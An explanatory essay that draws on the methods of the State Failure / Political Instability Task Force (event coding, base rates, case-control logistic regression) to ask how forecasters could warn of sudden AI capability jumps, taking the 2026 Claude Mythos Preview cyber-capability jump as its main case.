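# What state-failure forecasting models teach about early warning for sudden AI capability jumps

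## State-failure forecasting and the question it raises for AI

State-failure forecasters use public statistics to estimate which countries are likely to suffer civil war, regime collapse or mass killing in the next few years. The US government began funding this work in 1994 through a group of researchers called the State Failure Task Force, and several universities and research institutes now publish their own forecasts. Forecasters need to warn officials of a rare and damaging event early enough for them to act, without raising the alarm so often that officials stop listening.

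Companies and governments that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. An AI model may gain a dangerous ability faster than anyone had planned for, or a system that millions of people use may fail. Could forecasters warn of such events as the Task Force tried to do for civil wars? The answer depends on how the Task Force's method works, how well it has forecast state failure, and which of its parts have a counterpart in AI.

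### The State Failure Task Force

The idea of a "failed state" was new when the work began. In *The Problem of “State Failure” and the Complex Societal-Systems Approach*, Marshall and Cole trace its use in policy debate to a 1992 magazine article by Helman and Ratner, whose examples were Bosnia, Cambodia, Liberia and Somalia. The Cold War had just ended, many weak governments had lost a superpower's backing, and armed conflict worldwide was at its peak.

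In 1994 Vice President Al Gore asked for a study, and the CIA set up the Task Force to carry it out. The Wilson Center's *ECSP Report 5*, which printed excerpts from the group's second round of findings, describes the goal as identifying what distinguished the states that failed over the previous forty years from those that averted crisis. In its first report, which Marshall and Cole quote, the Task Force went further and promised senior policymakers a method for finding the "key factors and critical thresholds signaling a high risk of crisis" about two years ahead.

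A factor that helps explain a war may be useless for forecasting one, and vice versa. An assassination may explain a great deal about why a war began in a particular month, but forecasters can't observe it two years ahead. It is a trigger, a short-lived event that sets off a crisis where risk is already high. Infant mortality explains little about any single war, but statisticians record it for most countries every year. A two-year forecast has to rely on slow-changing conditions like this, which are called structural indicators.

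The members first defined failure narrowly, as a collapse of central authority lasting several years. They found fewer than twenty cases since 1955, too few for statistical analysis, so they widened the definition to include civil wars, genocides, political mass killings and abrupt turns away from democracy. In 2003 the group renamed itself the Political Instability Task Force. Marshall and Cole explain that "failure" sounded pejorative and that American foreign policy was mainly concerned with lesser kinds of instability.

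The project was unusually open for the CIA. The researchers used only open sources, not intelligence reporting, and spoke for themselves rather than the government. This openness let outsiders check the work. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001), the first independent scholarly evaluation, found that errors of method had made the forecast probabilities too large and the claims of success exaggerated. King and Zeng also called the group's data the best in existence on the subject and used them to build better forecasts.

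Marshall (2008), in *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States*, attributed the Task Force's low public profile largely to its CIA connection. Marshall, a member since 1998, noted that the Task Force had not yet published its findings in a major professional journal, and knew of no other working system that aimed to warn of instability inside individual states. The journal article appeared in January 2010. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, presented a model that used only four variables to forecast instability two years ahead.

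The project's history after that is harder to follow. George Mason University housed the data and analysis until 2012, the year Jack Goldstone left the Task Force. The university's *Political Instability Task Force* page directs later enquiries to the Center for Systemic Peace, a Virginia research group that Marshall leads. The Center lost its US government funding, which had come through the Task Force, on 29 February 2020. By then, Michael Ward, a Task Force consultant, had written an algorithm to automatically produce the democracy and autocracy scores that the Center had been supplying. The public list of the Task Force's events, on the Center's *Data Page*, covers 1955 to 2018. It is unclear from these records whether the CIA still uses the Task Force or any version of its model.

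Newer systems publish forecasts far more often. VIEWS, which Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lead together, issues forecasts every month for up to three years ahead, according to Uppsala University's *VIEWS* page. PRIO's *VIEWS* page describes its main output as the number of deaths to expect in conflicts that involve a state. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, runs a Conflict Alert System (CAST), which makes weekly forecasts of how many violent events each country will see in each of the next six four-week periods, according to ACLED's *CAST methodology*. A third system, ConflictForecast, draws on the topics of more than five million newspaper articles. VIEWS and CAST mostly forecast amounts of violence, which is easier in some places than answering the Task Force's question, because a war in its fifth year will probably reach its sixth.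 *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found considerable differences in design between such systems but significant overlap in the countries at highest risk. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because systems that draw on similar public data can also share their mistakes.

### Why anyone would want a warning about AI

The AI models discussed here are programs that companies train on very large amounts of text, computer code and other data. Once trained, they can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its developers do not program its abilities one by one, so they find out what it can do largely by testing it. These tests are called capability evaluations. For example, testers might give the model software with a known security flaw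 and record whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack.

A capability jump is a gain clearly larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. Hacking ability shows most clearly why timing matters. The same skill helps people repair software and break into it. If models improved at hacking gradually, banks, hospitals and software makers could fix their systems along the way. But when one model is suddenly much better than the last, as Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview to be in April 2026, everyone who depends on old code has to catch up quickly.

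An evaluation on its own gives poor warning of a capability jump because it measures what a finished model can already do. By the time of the test, the developer has the model, and so does anyone who has stolen it. Several developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, but safeguards take time to build. A forecast would have to come earlier, before or during training.

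The other event worth warning about is a deployment crisis, in which an AI system already in use causes serious, fast-spreading harm or stops working while many people rely on it. This can happen without any new ability. If thousands of firms have built their customer service or their accounts on one model, a single fault affects them all at once. To anticipate such a crisis, forecasters would track small failures in the field and how many users depend on the same supplier, rather than the training and test results they would watch for a capability jump.

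### The vocabulary of warning

Forecasters use a small set of measures to judge any warning system, and an invented example illustrates most of them. Suppose they score 100 countries that are stable today and flag the 23 with the highest scores. Over the next two years, five of the 100 break down.

| | Breakdown followed | No breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 76 | 77 |
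| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs, here 5 in 100. Real onsets, where an event starts in a previously stable country, are rarer. Goldstone and colleagues counted them in 1.9 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year).

The hit rate is the share of actual events that the system flagged in advance, here four out of five, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flags that came true, here four out of 23, or about 17 percent. The other 19 flagged countries, where nothing happened, were false alarms. An official asking whether the forecasters would have seen the last crisis coming needs the hit rate, while one deciding whether to believe a current flag needs the precision.

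Accuracy alone is nearly useless for judging forecasts of rare events. The forecasters in the example classified 80 of the 100 countries correctly, while someone who never issued a warning would have been right about 95.

All these figures except the base rate depend on the cutoff score above which forecasters flag a country. If they flagged only the ten highest-scoring countries, they might catch three breakdowns with seven false alarms, which would lower the hit rate to 60 percent and raise the precision to 30 percent. To judge the scores without choosing a cutoff, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen event case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event case. The example contains 5 × 95 = 475 such pairs. If the country that broke down has the higher score in 399 of them, the AUROC is 399/475,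 or 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

A model can have a high AUROC but very low precision if the event it predicts is rare. If there were 9,500 stable countries instead of 95, with scores distributed the same way, the AUROC would still be 0.84 and the hit rate 80 percent, but the four correct flags would come with 1,900 false alarms. A reader who sees a high AUROC reported for an AI warning method therefore also needs to know how rare the event is.

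Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event. Forecasters who need last year's statistics may wait months for them, and each month of waiting shortens the two-year lead time. Marshall argued that earlier warnings leave a broader choice of responses, and proposed working in two stages, in which a global model identifies the places at higher risk and analysts then follow events there closely. A precision of 17 percent may be acceptable under that plan, since a false alarm only takes up some analysts' time, but it would be a bad basis for sending troops or halting a company's main product. *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reported that such models had so far helped to sound alarms but had not helped anyone develop plans for dealing with a crisis.

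### How AI developers differ from countries

The most obvious obstacle is the small number of cases. The Center for Systemic Peace keeps records on 167 countries, every independent state with at least 500,000 people, and the 2010 model drew on about 7,500 country-years that contained 141 episodes of instability. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and a few years of history. Tracking five developers for five years would give 25 developer-years. If capability jumps were as rare as onsets of instability, we would expect about 0.5 jumps in that whole record. Jumps may well be more common than that, but there would still be only 25 observations.

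Counting individual models would add more rows of data but less new evidence than it seems, because successive models from one company share staff, methods and code. Political forecasters have a milder form of this problem. Marshall and Cole complain that the usual statistical methods treat countries as independent when they belong to a single, increasingly connected system. This is perhaps tolerable with 167 countries, but it is much harder to ignore with five companies that hire each other's engineers and copy each other's techniques.

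The age of the data is a problem, as well as the amount. The Task Force assumed that the conditions that preceded a state's breakdown in the 1960s could help identify breakdowns decades later. But AI developers have changed how they build and train models several times within a few years, so a pattern from 2023 may already be out of date.

Political forecasters work mostly from public data, which is why King and Zeng could find and correct the Task Force's errors. In AI, developers hold the most informative data (results during training, internal tests, and the abilities of models that nobody outside has used) and decide what to publish and when. An outsider would need a developer's permission to check its forecast as King and Zeng checked the Task Force's. Public data, however, depend on continued funding. Since its funding ended, the Center for Systemic Peace has delayed or withheld updates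 to its regime scores until it finds new money.

In some ways, AI developers are better placed than political forecasters to get early warnings and act on them. Political forecasters wait for annual statistics, while a developer can test a model repeatedly during training. The CIA's forecasters could warn American officials that a foreign government was likely to fall, but those officials might have had little influence there. A frontier model's developer can slow the training run or keep the finished model in-house until safeguards are ready.

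## Defining the event: state failures and AI capability jumps

Forecasters have to define the event before they can say how often their warnings come true. The base rate, hit rate and precision all depend on that definition, and two people who code the same history differently may disagree about whether a forecast was right. To address this, the Task Force wrote down rules and applied them to every country. AI researchers now have a scale they could use to write similar rules, but their best-documented jump shows how much the result depends on the details.

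### The Task Force's coding rules

For their 2010 model, Goldstone and colleagues defined a civil war as a conflict involving state forces that kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. The onset is the first year with 100 deaths. The war ends when deaths fall below 100 a year and stay there for three years.

The researchers identified regime changes mainly with the Polity scale, a 21-point score from full autocracy to full democracy. A fall of six or more points within three years counts as an adverse regime change. A military takeover that moves a country from 8 to 1 qualifies, but a government that gradually restricts its opponents and slips from 8 to 3 does not. The category also includes the collapse of central authority, as in Somalia in the early 1990s, radical revolutions such as Iran's in 1979, and contested break-ups such as Yugoslavia's in 1991. It excludes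 peaceful transitions to democracy and negotiated separations such as Czechoslovakia's in 1993. The researchers defined genocide and politicide (the mass killing of political opponents) in words rather than with a number.

These events often occur together. A coup may set off a civil war, and soldiers may then massacre a minority. Counting these as three events would exaggerate both how often states fail and how much independent evidence the researchers have. Goldstone and colleagues therefore merged events into one episode if they overlapped or if fewer than five years separated the end of one from the start of the next. The base rate of 1.9 percent comes from 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, of which 71 were combinations. The rest were 44 adverse regime changes, 13 ethnic wars, 12 revolutionary wars and one politicide.

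The rules work best in hindsight. A conflict that kills 150 people this year may grow into a civil war or fade away. Coders can classify it as a civil war only after the death toll passes 1,000, and they then date the onset back to this year. That suits researchers testing a model on history, but an official may not be able to tell at the time whether a warning has come true.

The category also includes very different events. A bloodless coup and a genocide have different causes and call for different responses, which is a reason to doubt that one model should cover both. But Goldstone and colleagues' model forecast both civil wars and nonviolent democratic reversals, which they took as a sign that the two share common factors. They also found that political institutions predicted better than economic resources even when they looked at civil wars alone.

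Pooling different kinds of state failure suits forecasters, partly because it gives them more cases to work with. Twelve revolutionary wars would be too few to support much of a model. Pooling is less useful to officials, who may receive a warning and still not know whether to prepare for refugees or a coup. AI forecasters face a similar choice. A single index of general ability draws on more data, but officials worry about particular skills, such as hacking, which may not improve at the same rate as the others.

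### A scale for AI capability

The Polity scale gives every country one number a year, whereas AI researchers start with scores from hundreds of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark is informative only over a limited range of ability. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test with equally difficult questions is very sensitive to differences in ability near that difficulty and insensitive elsewhere. Mixing easy and hard questions widens the range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. Either way, strong models eventually score close to the maximum, and researchers call the test saturated because it can no longer separate them.

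The research institute Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach, and proposed it partly as a way to detect rapid accelerations in AI progress. It borrows from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

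expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on it. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and the same model should score 72 percent. Rearranging the formula shows that going from 20 to 80 percent takes (2 × ln 4)/α points of capability, which is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

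Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit the scores of real models. This works because the tests overlap, so two models with no benchmark in common can be linked through a third that shares one with each of them. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes give little information about its position. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

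Release dates play no part in the calculation. Researchers can therefore plot the scores against time, draw a trend line through the leading models and measure how far a new model sits above it. Dividing that gap by the slope of the line converts it into time:

months ahead of trend = 12 × (points above the line) / (points gained per year)

Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes figures the company published in April 2026. Its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead (12 × 5.8/13.6). Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was one point above the trend, or less than a month ahead.

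A coder could then adapt the Polity rule and count a model as a jump if it arrives at least six months ahead of trend. Six months would be a convention, like the six points on the Polity scale. Mythos Preview would narrowly miss the threshold on this general index. Deployment crises would need a separate rule because test scores do not measure them.

The choice of scale can also create or hide a jump. Another popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A rule that counted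 every sudden tenfold gain would treat the two as equal.

### How large was the Mythos jump?

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability and restricted it to selected organisations. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI built a version of the ECI from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. On this index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

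On the central estimates, a six-month rule would count Mythos Preview as a jump and exclude GPT-5.5. That classification is uncertain, because the interval for Mythos Preview includes a true lead of only three months. Political coders also have doubtful cases, but they seldom have to classify an event whose size could be anywhere from half to twice the cutoff.

Epoch AI traced the early confusion to two causes. First, some testers had used a version of Mythos Preview saved partway through its development, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Second, many of the benchmarks available at first were nearly saturated. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release, that Mythos Preview solved every challenge it attempted on the Cybench benchmark. A perfect score shows that a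 model is above the level of the test but not how far above. The gap became visible after researchers released harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *How good is Mythos?* likewise found that some of the evidence fitted either a model exactly on trend or one several months ahead.

All this concerns writing a working attack on a known flaw. Hacking also involves finding flaws, and Epoch AI could find no unsaturated benchmark for that, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations disclosed. The number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and by 262 percent in May.

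The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look, so this apparent jump may partly reflect more searching. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage so that partners could search their own code with Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The case of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, gives some support for this. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at writing attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false positives and better judging which flaws mattered. A coder would have to choose which of these skills "hacking" refers to before deciding whether a jump took place.

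### A single jump or a faster trend

Anthropic also asked whether Mythos Preview marked a change in the company's overall pace. In the system card it divided the history of its leading models at a chosen point, fitted a straight line to each part and compared the slopes. It repeated the calculation with the break at each of the three previous models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that reproduces the legend of Anthropic's chart, lists the results:

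| Break placed at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Every row uses the same models and scores, but the rate of progress either almost doubled or more than quadrupled, depending on where the second line begins. The last row is so high because only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. Over two months, a one-point error in either score changes the slope by about six points a year, and the error bar on Mythos Preview was several points wide.

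Estimates in months have the same problem. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the system card, takes its title from the steepest slope, which implies 8.6 months of progress in two. The post also compares the two scores as read off the chart, which differ by about eight points, or roughly six months of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the two months that passed leaves a lead over trend of between six and seven months by the first method and about four by the second. Anthropic's trend line gave a lead of five months.

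A jump can be a step, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level, or it can be the start of a steeper slope. The difference matters for warning because a steeper slope means that later models will also arrive sooner than planned. The models Anthropic built after Mythos Preview suggested that its jump was a step. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, whereas a compounding acceleration should have carried it further. By September Anthropic was describing the Mythos jump as "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

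METR, an outside evaluator that spent eleven weeks studying the company, reached a different view in November. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Both accounts may be partly right. A pseudonymous commenter redrew METR's chart and found that a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

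Anyone coding these events must also choose whose models to track. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited later from the same advance. A coder who tracks each company separately would record two events, while one who tracks the best model in the world would see the clearest break in 2024.

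The shape of the curve is uncertain even for that earlier break. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later models. On three measures, separate straight lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models did best, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI has also acknowledged that looking for a single break may be the wrong method if real accelerations are more continuous.

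The Task Force's rules address some of these difficulties. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were both well above the old trend line, and a careless coder would record each as a new jump. Following the Task Force's practice of merging closely spaced events, coders could treat them as one episode, at least until enough models have followed to establish a new trend. They could also name the index and the companies in advance, so that nobody can choose them later to make a better story.

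A difficulty that is harder to remove is that Anthropic recalculates every score whenever it adds new data. Mythos 5 went from 161.29 in June to 159.46 in September without any change to the model. The drop is within the error bars, but it equals about six weeks of progress at the old rate, which is enough to push a borderline case across a cutoff.

Borderline cases have already caused trouble. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the company's test has been whether AI itself has doubled the pace of progress. In August it reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Given the uncertainty, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2. A five-point fall on the Polity scale is a similar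 near miss, but anyone can look up the scores, move the cutoff and count again. Outsiders can't do this for Anthropic's result, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Smooth progress and sudden thresholds

An older dispute is whether sudden gains are real or result from how researchers score models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, models did little better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests on small models will give no warning of them.

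Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often produced the leap. The usual method gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit, the same as for a nonsense answer. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. In 2026, researchers at MIT found that AI's performance on ordinary work tasks also improves smoothly.

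But partial credit is not always what matters. A hacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a bank has not broken in. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the whole task is then the chance per step multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Success on each step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 82% | 2% |
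| 86% | 5% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 94% | 29% |
| 98% | 67% |

From each row to the next, the success rate per step rises by four percentage points, but the success rate on the whole task rises by three points, then seven, 17 and 38. Someone measuring single steps would report steady progress, while someone measuring complete break-ins would see very little for a long time and then a rapid rise. Both would be right, but a bank would have good reason to care more about complete break-ins. This is fairly encouraging for forecasters, who might be able to extrapolate the success rate on single steps to estimate when the rate of complete break-ins will rise sharply.

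In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others, and a model that notices a mistake can go back and correct it. Attackers can also try again. At 90 percent per step, a single attempt succeeds 12 percent of the time, but ten independent attempts would give a 73 percent chance of at least one success. The date when a model crosses the threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the coder allows. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step network attack, and it became the first model to complete every step in at least one attempt. The milestone might have come later if the institute had required success on most attempts.

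The scoring argument probably doesn't explain the Mythos jump. A benchmark that requires long chains of correct steps would tend to have a steep slope in the ECI formula, so a large rise in its score would translate into a smaller rise in capability. The cyber index makes this adjustment for every benchmark, and Mythos Preview still came out seven months ahead. Also, the dispute over emergence was mostly about making similar models larger, while Anthropic attributed its faster progress to particular advances by its human researchers. A new training method can produce a jump even if abilities rise smoothly with size.

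### How often jumps happen

A warning system also needs a base rate, but the history of technology offers only a rough one. The research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and by 2020 had found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at its previous rate. The first nuclear weapons did this for the power of explosives. Large discontinuities do occur, then, but these figures are a poor base rate for AI for two reasons. The group looked at many of the trends because someone had already suggested a jump there, which inflates the share. A seven-month lead like that of Mythos Preview would also be far too small to make the list.

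AI's own record is on the right scale but very short. Suppose Mythos Preview was the only jump of six months or more on Epoch AI's cyber index between early 2025 and mid-2026. One event in a year and a half suggests a rate of about two every three years. But if jumps occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval around a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true rate could be anywhere from one jump in 60 years to nearly four a year. The same calculation for the Task Force's 141 episodes gives a base rate between 1.6 and 2.2 percent of country-years.

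Coders could get more cases by loosening the definition, as the Task Force did. Lowering the cutoff to three months would include GPT-5.5, but its lead might have been as small as one month, and a lead that short is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

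## How the state-failure model was built from few cases

AI forecasters have only a handful of possible jumps to learn from. The Task Force had 141 episodes of instability, but even that is few when dozens of conditions might explain them, so Goldstone and colleagues borrowed the case-control study from medicine. Doctors who study a rare cancer start with patients who already have it (the cases), rather than following a million healthy people until some fall ill. They then choose some similar people without the cancer (the controls) and look for differences in the two groups' pasts.

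### Matching each onset with stable countries

The researchers used 117 of the 141 episodes. They dropped the other 24 because the country was too new, or the episode began too early, for them to have reliable data from two years before. For each remaining onset, they randomly chose three countries in the same region that were stable at the time as controls, 351 in all, and compared conditions in the four countries two years before the onset. For example, if a country in sub-Saharan Africa broke down in 1969, its controls came from countries in that region that were free of instability from at least 1965 to 1971, and the researchers used data from 1967.

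Matching by region and year stops the model from merely learning which parts of the world are unstable. About 35 percent of the episodes took place in sub-Saharan Africa. If the controls had come from anywhere in the world, many would have been in Europe and North America, and the model might have done little more than tell continents apart. Goldstone and colleagues also ran their finished model on African cases and controls alone, and it classified about 85 percent of them correctly. But matching also prevents researchers from measuring how much the region or the period itself matters.

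Using only three controls per case loses little information, even with thousands of stable country-years available, because events are much more informative than non-events. King and Zeng (2001) showed this in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. One of their examples was a dataset on wars between countries, with a row for each pair of countries in each year. Only 1,042 of its 303,814 rows recorded a war. Most of the rest described pairs such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, which have little to do with each other and were never likely to fight. A researcher adding a variable could collect it for all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, and save about 99 percent of the cost. Each extra non-event adds less information once non-events outnumber events, so King and Zeng seldom recommend more than two to five per event.

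A small random sample can be unrepresentative, so Goldstone and colleagues drew three separate sets of 351 controls and fitted the model to each. The results were nearly the same.

The choice of controls made the task easier in one respect. A control had to stay stable for at least four years after the year its data came from, which a forecaster can't know in advance. This rule removed countries that were close to a crisis, which are the hardest to tell apart from the cases. The researchers' later test on nearly all countries from 1995 to 2004 did not filter the stable ones this way.

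### How the comparison becomes a model

Logistic regression is the standard method for relating a yes-or-no event to a set of conditions. It works with odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. For a country in matched set s, the model is

ln(odds of onset) = a<sub>s</sub> + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

where each x is a condition in that country, such as its infant mortality, and each b is the weight of that condition, which is the same everywhere. The term a<sub>s</sub> is a baseline for the set's region and year.

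With 117 sets, an ordinary logistic regression would have to estimate 117 baselines from only 468 observations. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by changing the question. Given that exactly one of these four countries broke down, how likely is it that it was the one that actually did? If B is the sum of a country's weighted conditions (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), the answer is

e^(B of the case) / (e^(B of the case) + e^(B of control 1) + e^(B of control 2) + e^(B of control 3))

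The baseline would multiply every term by the same amount, so it cancels out. The computer then looks for the weights that maximize the product of all 117 probabilities. *Nested case–control sampling without replacement* explains that the method compares each case only with its own controls.

A country's e^B shows how its odds compare with those of a reference country. Suppose a set has four countries, exactly one of which broke down. They are alike except that one has a type of regime that multiplies the odds by 37. The model would give a 37/(37 + 1 + 1 + 1) chance, or about 92 percent, that this was the country that broke down. Someone who knew nothing about the four would say 25 percent. The baselines have cancelled out, so the model does not give the probability that any of the four would break down.

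### The four predictors

The finished model has four predictors: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and state-led discrimination. Each odds ratio below is the factor by which a condition multiplies the odds of an onset two years later, with the other conditions held equal.

| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | 1 (reference) | |
| Full democracy | 2.7 | 0.7–10.2 |
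| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.2–17.8 |
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5–16.0 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 | 13.5–101 |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th | 6.6 | 2.9–14.9 |
| Armed conflict in four or more bordering states | 22.0 | 3.4–142 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | 1.9 | 1.1–3.5 |

Regime type was the most powerful predictor. Earlier studies had often used the 21-point Polity score, but very different governments can get similar scores in the middle of that scale. Goldstone and colleagues instead classified regimes by two of the score's components, how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people can compete in politics. Full autocracies, such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, allow neither kind of competition. Full democracies, such as Costa Rica and Uruguay, have free elections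 and well-established political participation. Partial autocracies have some competition, but either restrict participation tightly or protect the chief executive from a real contest. Partial democracies elect the chief executive competitively but fall short of full democracy, for example because their elections are not entirely fair.

Factionalism means that rival blocs pursue their own interests and refuse to compromise. The researchers' examples are Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before the 2006 coup. They argue that most states contain people with reasons to rebel, but a united government nearly always has the force to defeat them. Rebellions and coups become dangerous when the elite is divided, and a partly democratic system with winner-take-all politics lets those divisions grow.

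Infant mortality is useful because it reflects more than medical care. King and Zeng treat it as a sign of how much a government does for its people. They point out that Cuba had a lower rate than the United States, and that Cuba's health minister chaired a meeting on every infant death. The measure can mislead in countries where foreign aid programmes have lowered the rate without much help from the government.

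Some of these effects are much less certain than others. Nearly half the countries in the 2003 data had four or more neighbours, but only 11 onsets occurred in countries with that many neighbours in conflict, so the odds ratio of 22 could plausibly be as low as 3 or as high as 142. Analysing each kind of instability separately makes the estimates even less certain. For adverse regime changes alone, factionalism has an odds ratio of 157, with an interval from 21 to 1,164. That leaves little doubt that factional democracies are more fragile than full autocracies, but how much more is largely unknown.

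Discrimination roughly triples the odds of civil war but has no clear effect on regime change.

To see how the predictors combine, consider two invented countries in the same region and year.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Regime | Partial democracy with factionalism: × 36.9 | Full autocracy: × 1 |
| Infant mortality | 25th percentile: × 1 | 75th percentile: × 6.6 |
| Four or more neighbours in conflict | No: × 1 | No: × 1 |
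| State-led discrimination | No: × 1 | Yes: × 1.9 |
| Combined odds | 36.9 | about 12.7 |

Country A is healthier and treats its minorities better, but its odds of an onset are nearly three times Country B's. If war broke out in four of Country B's neighbours, Country B's combined odds would rise to about 280, more than seven times Country A's.

These figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. If a full autocracy had a 0.1 percent chance of an onset, an otherwise identical factional democracy would have a chance of about 3.6 percent, or 36 times as high. If the autocracy's chance were 5 percent, the factional democracy's would be about 66 percent, or 13 times as high. The odds ratio is the same in both examples, so an official can't work out from the table alone whether a factional democracy's risk is 3.6 percent or 66 percent.

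### What the researchers tried and dropped

Goldstone and colleagues expected to need several complicated models, one for each kind of instability. They tested many variables from earlier research and published a partial list of 38 that added nothing significant to the four variables in their final model. The list includes income per person, economic growth, inflation, inequality, oil exports, ethnic diversity, the share of young people in the population, and mountainous terrain. Some of these predict instability on their own. Income, for instance, was significant in a model without infant mortality and the new regime categories, but not when the researchers added it to their final model.

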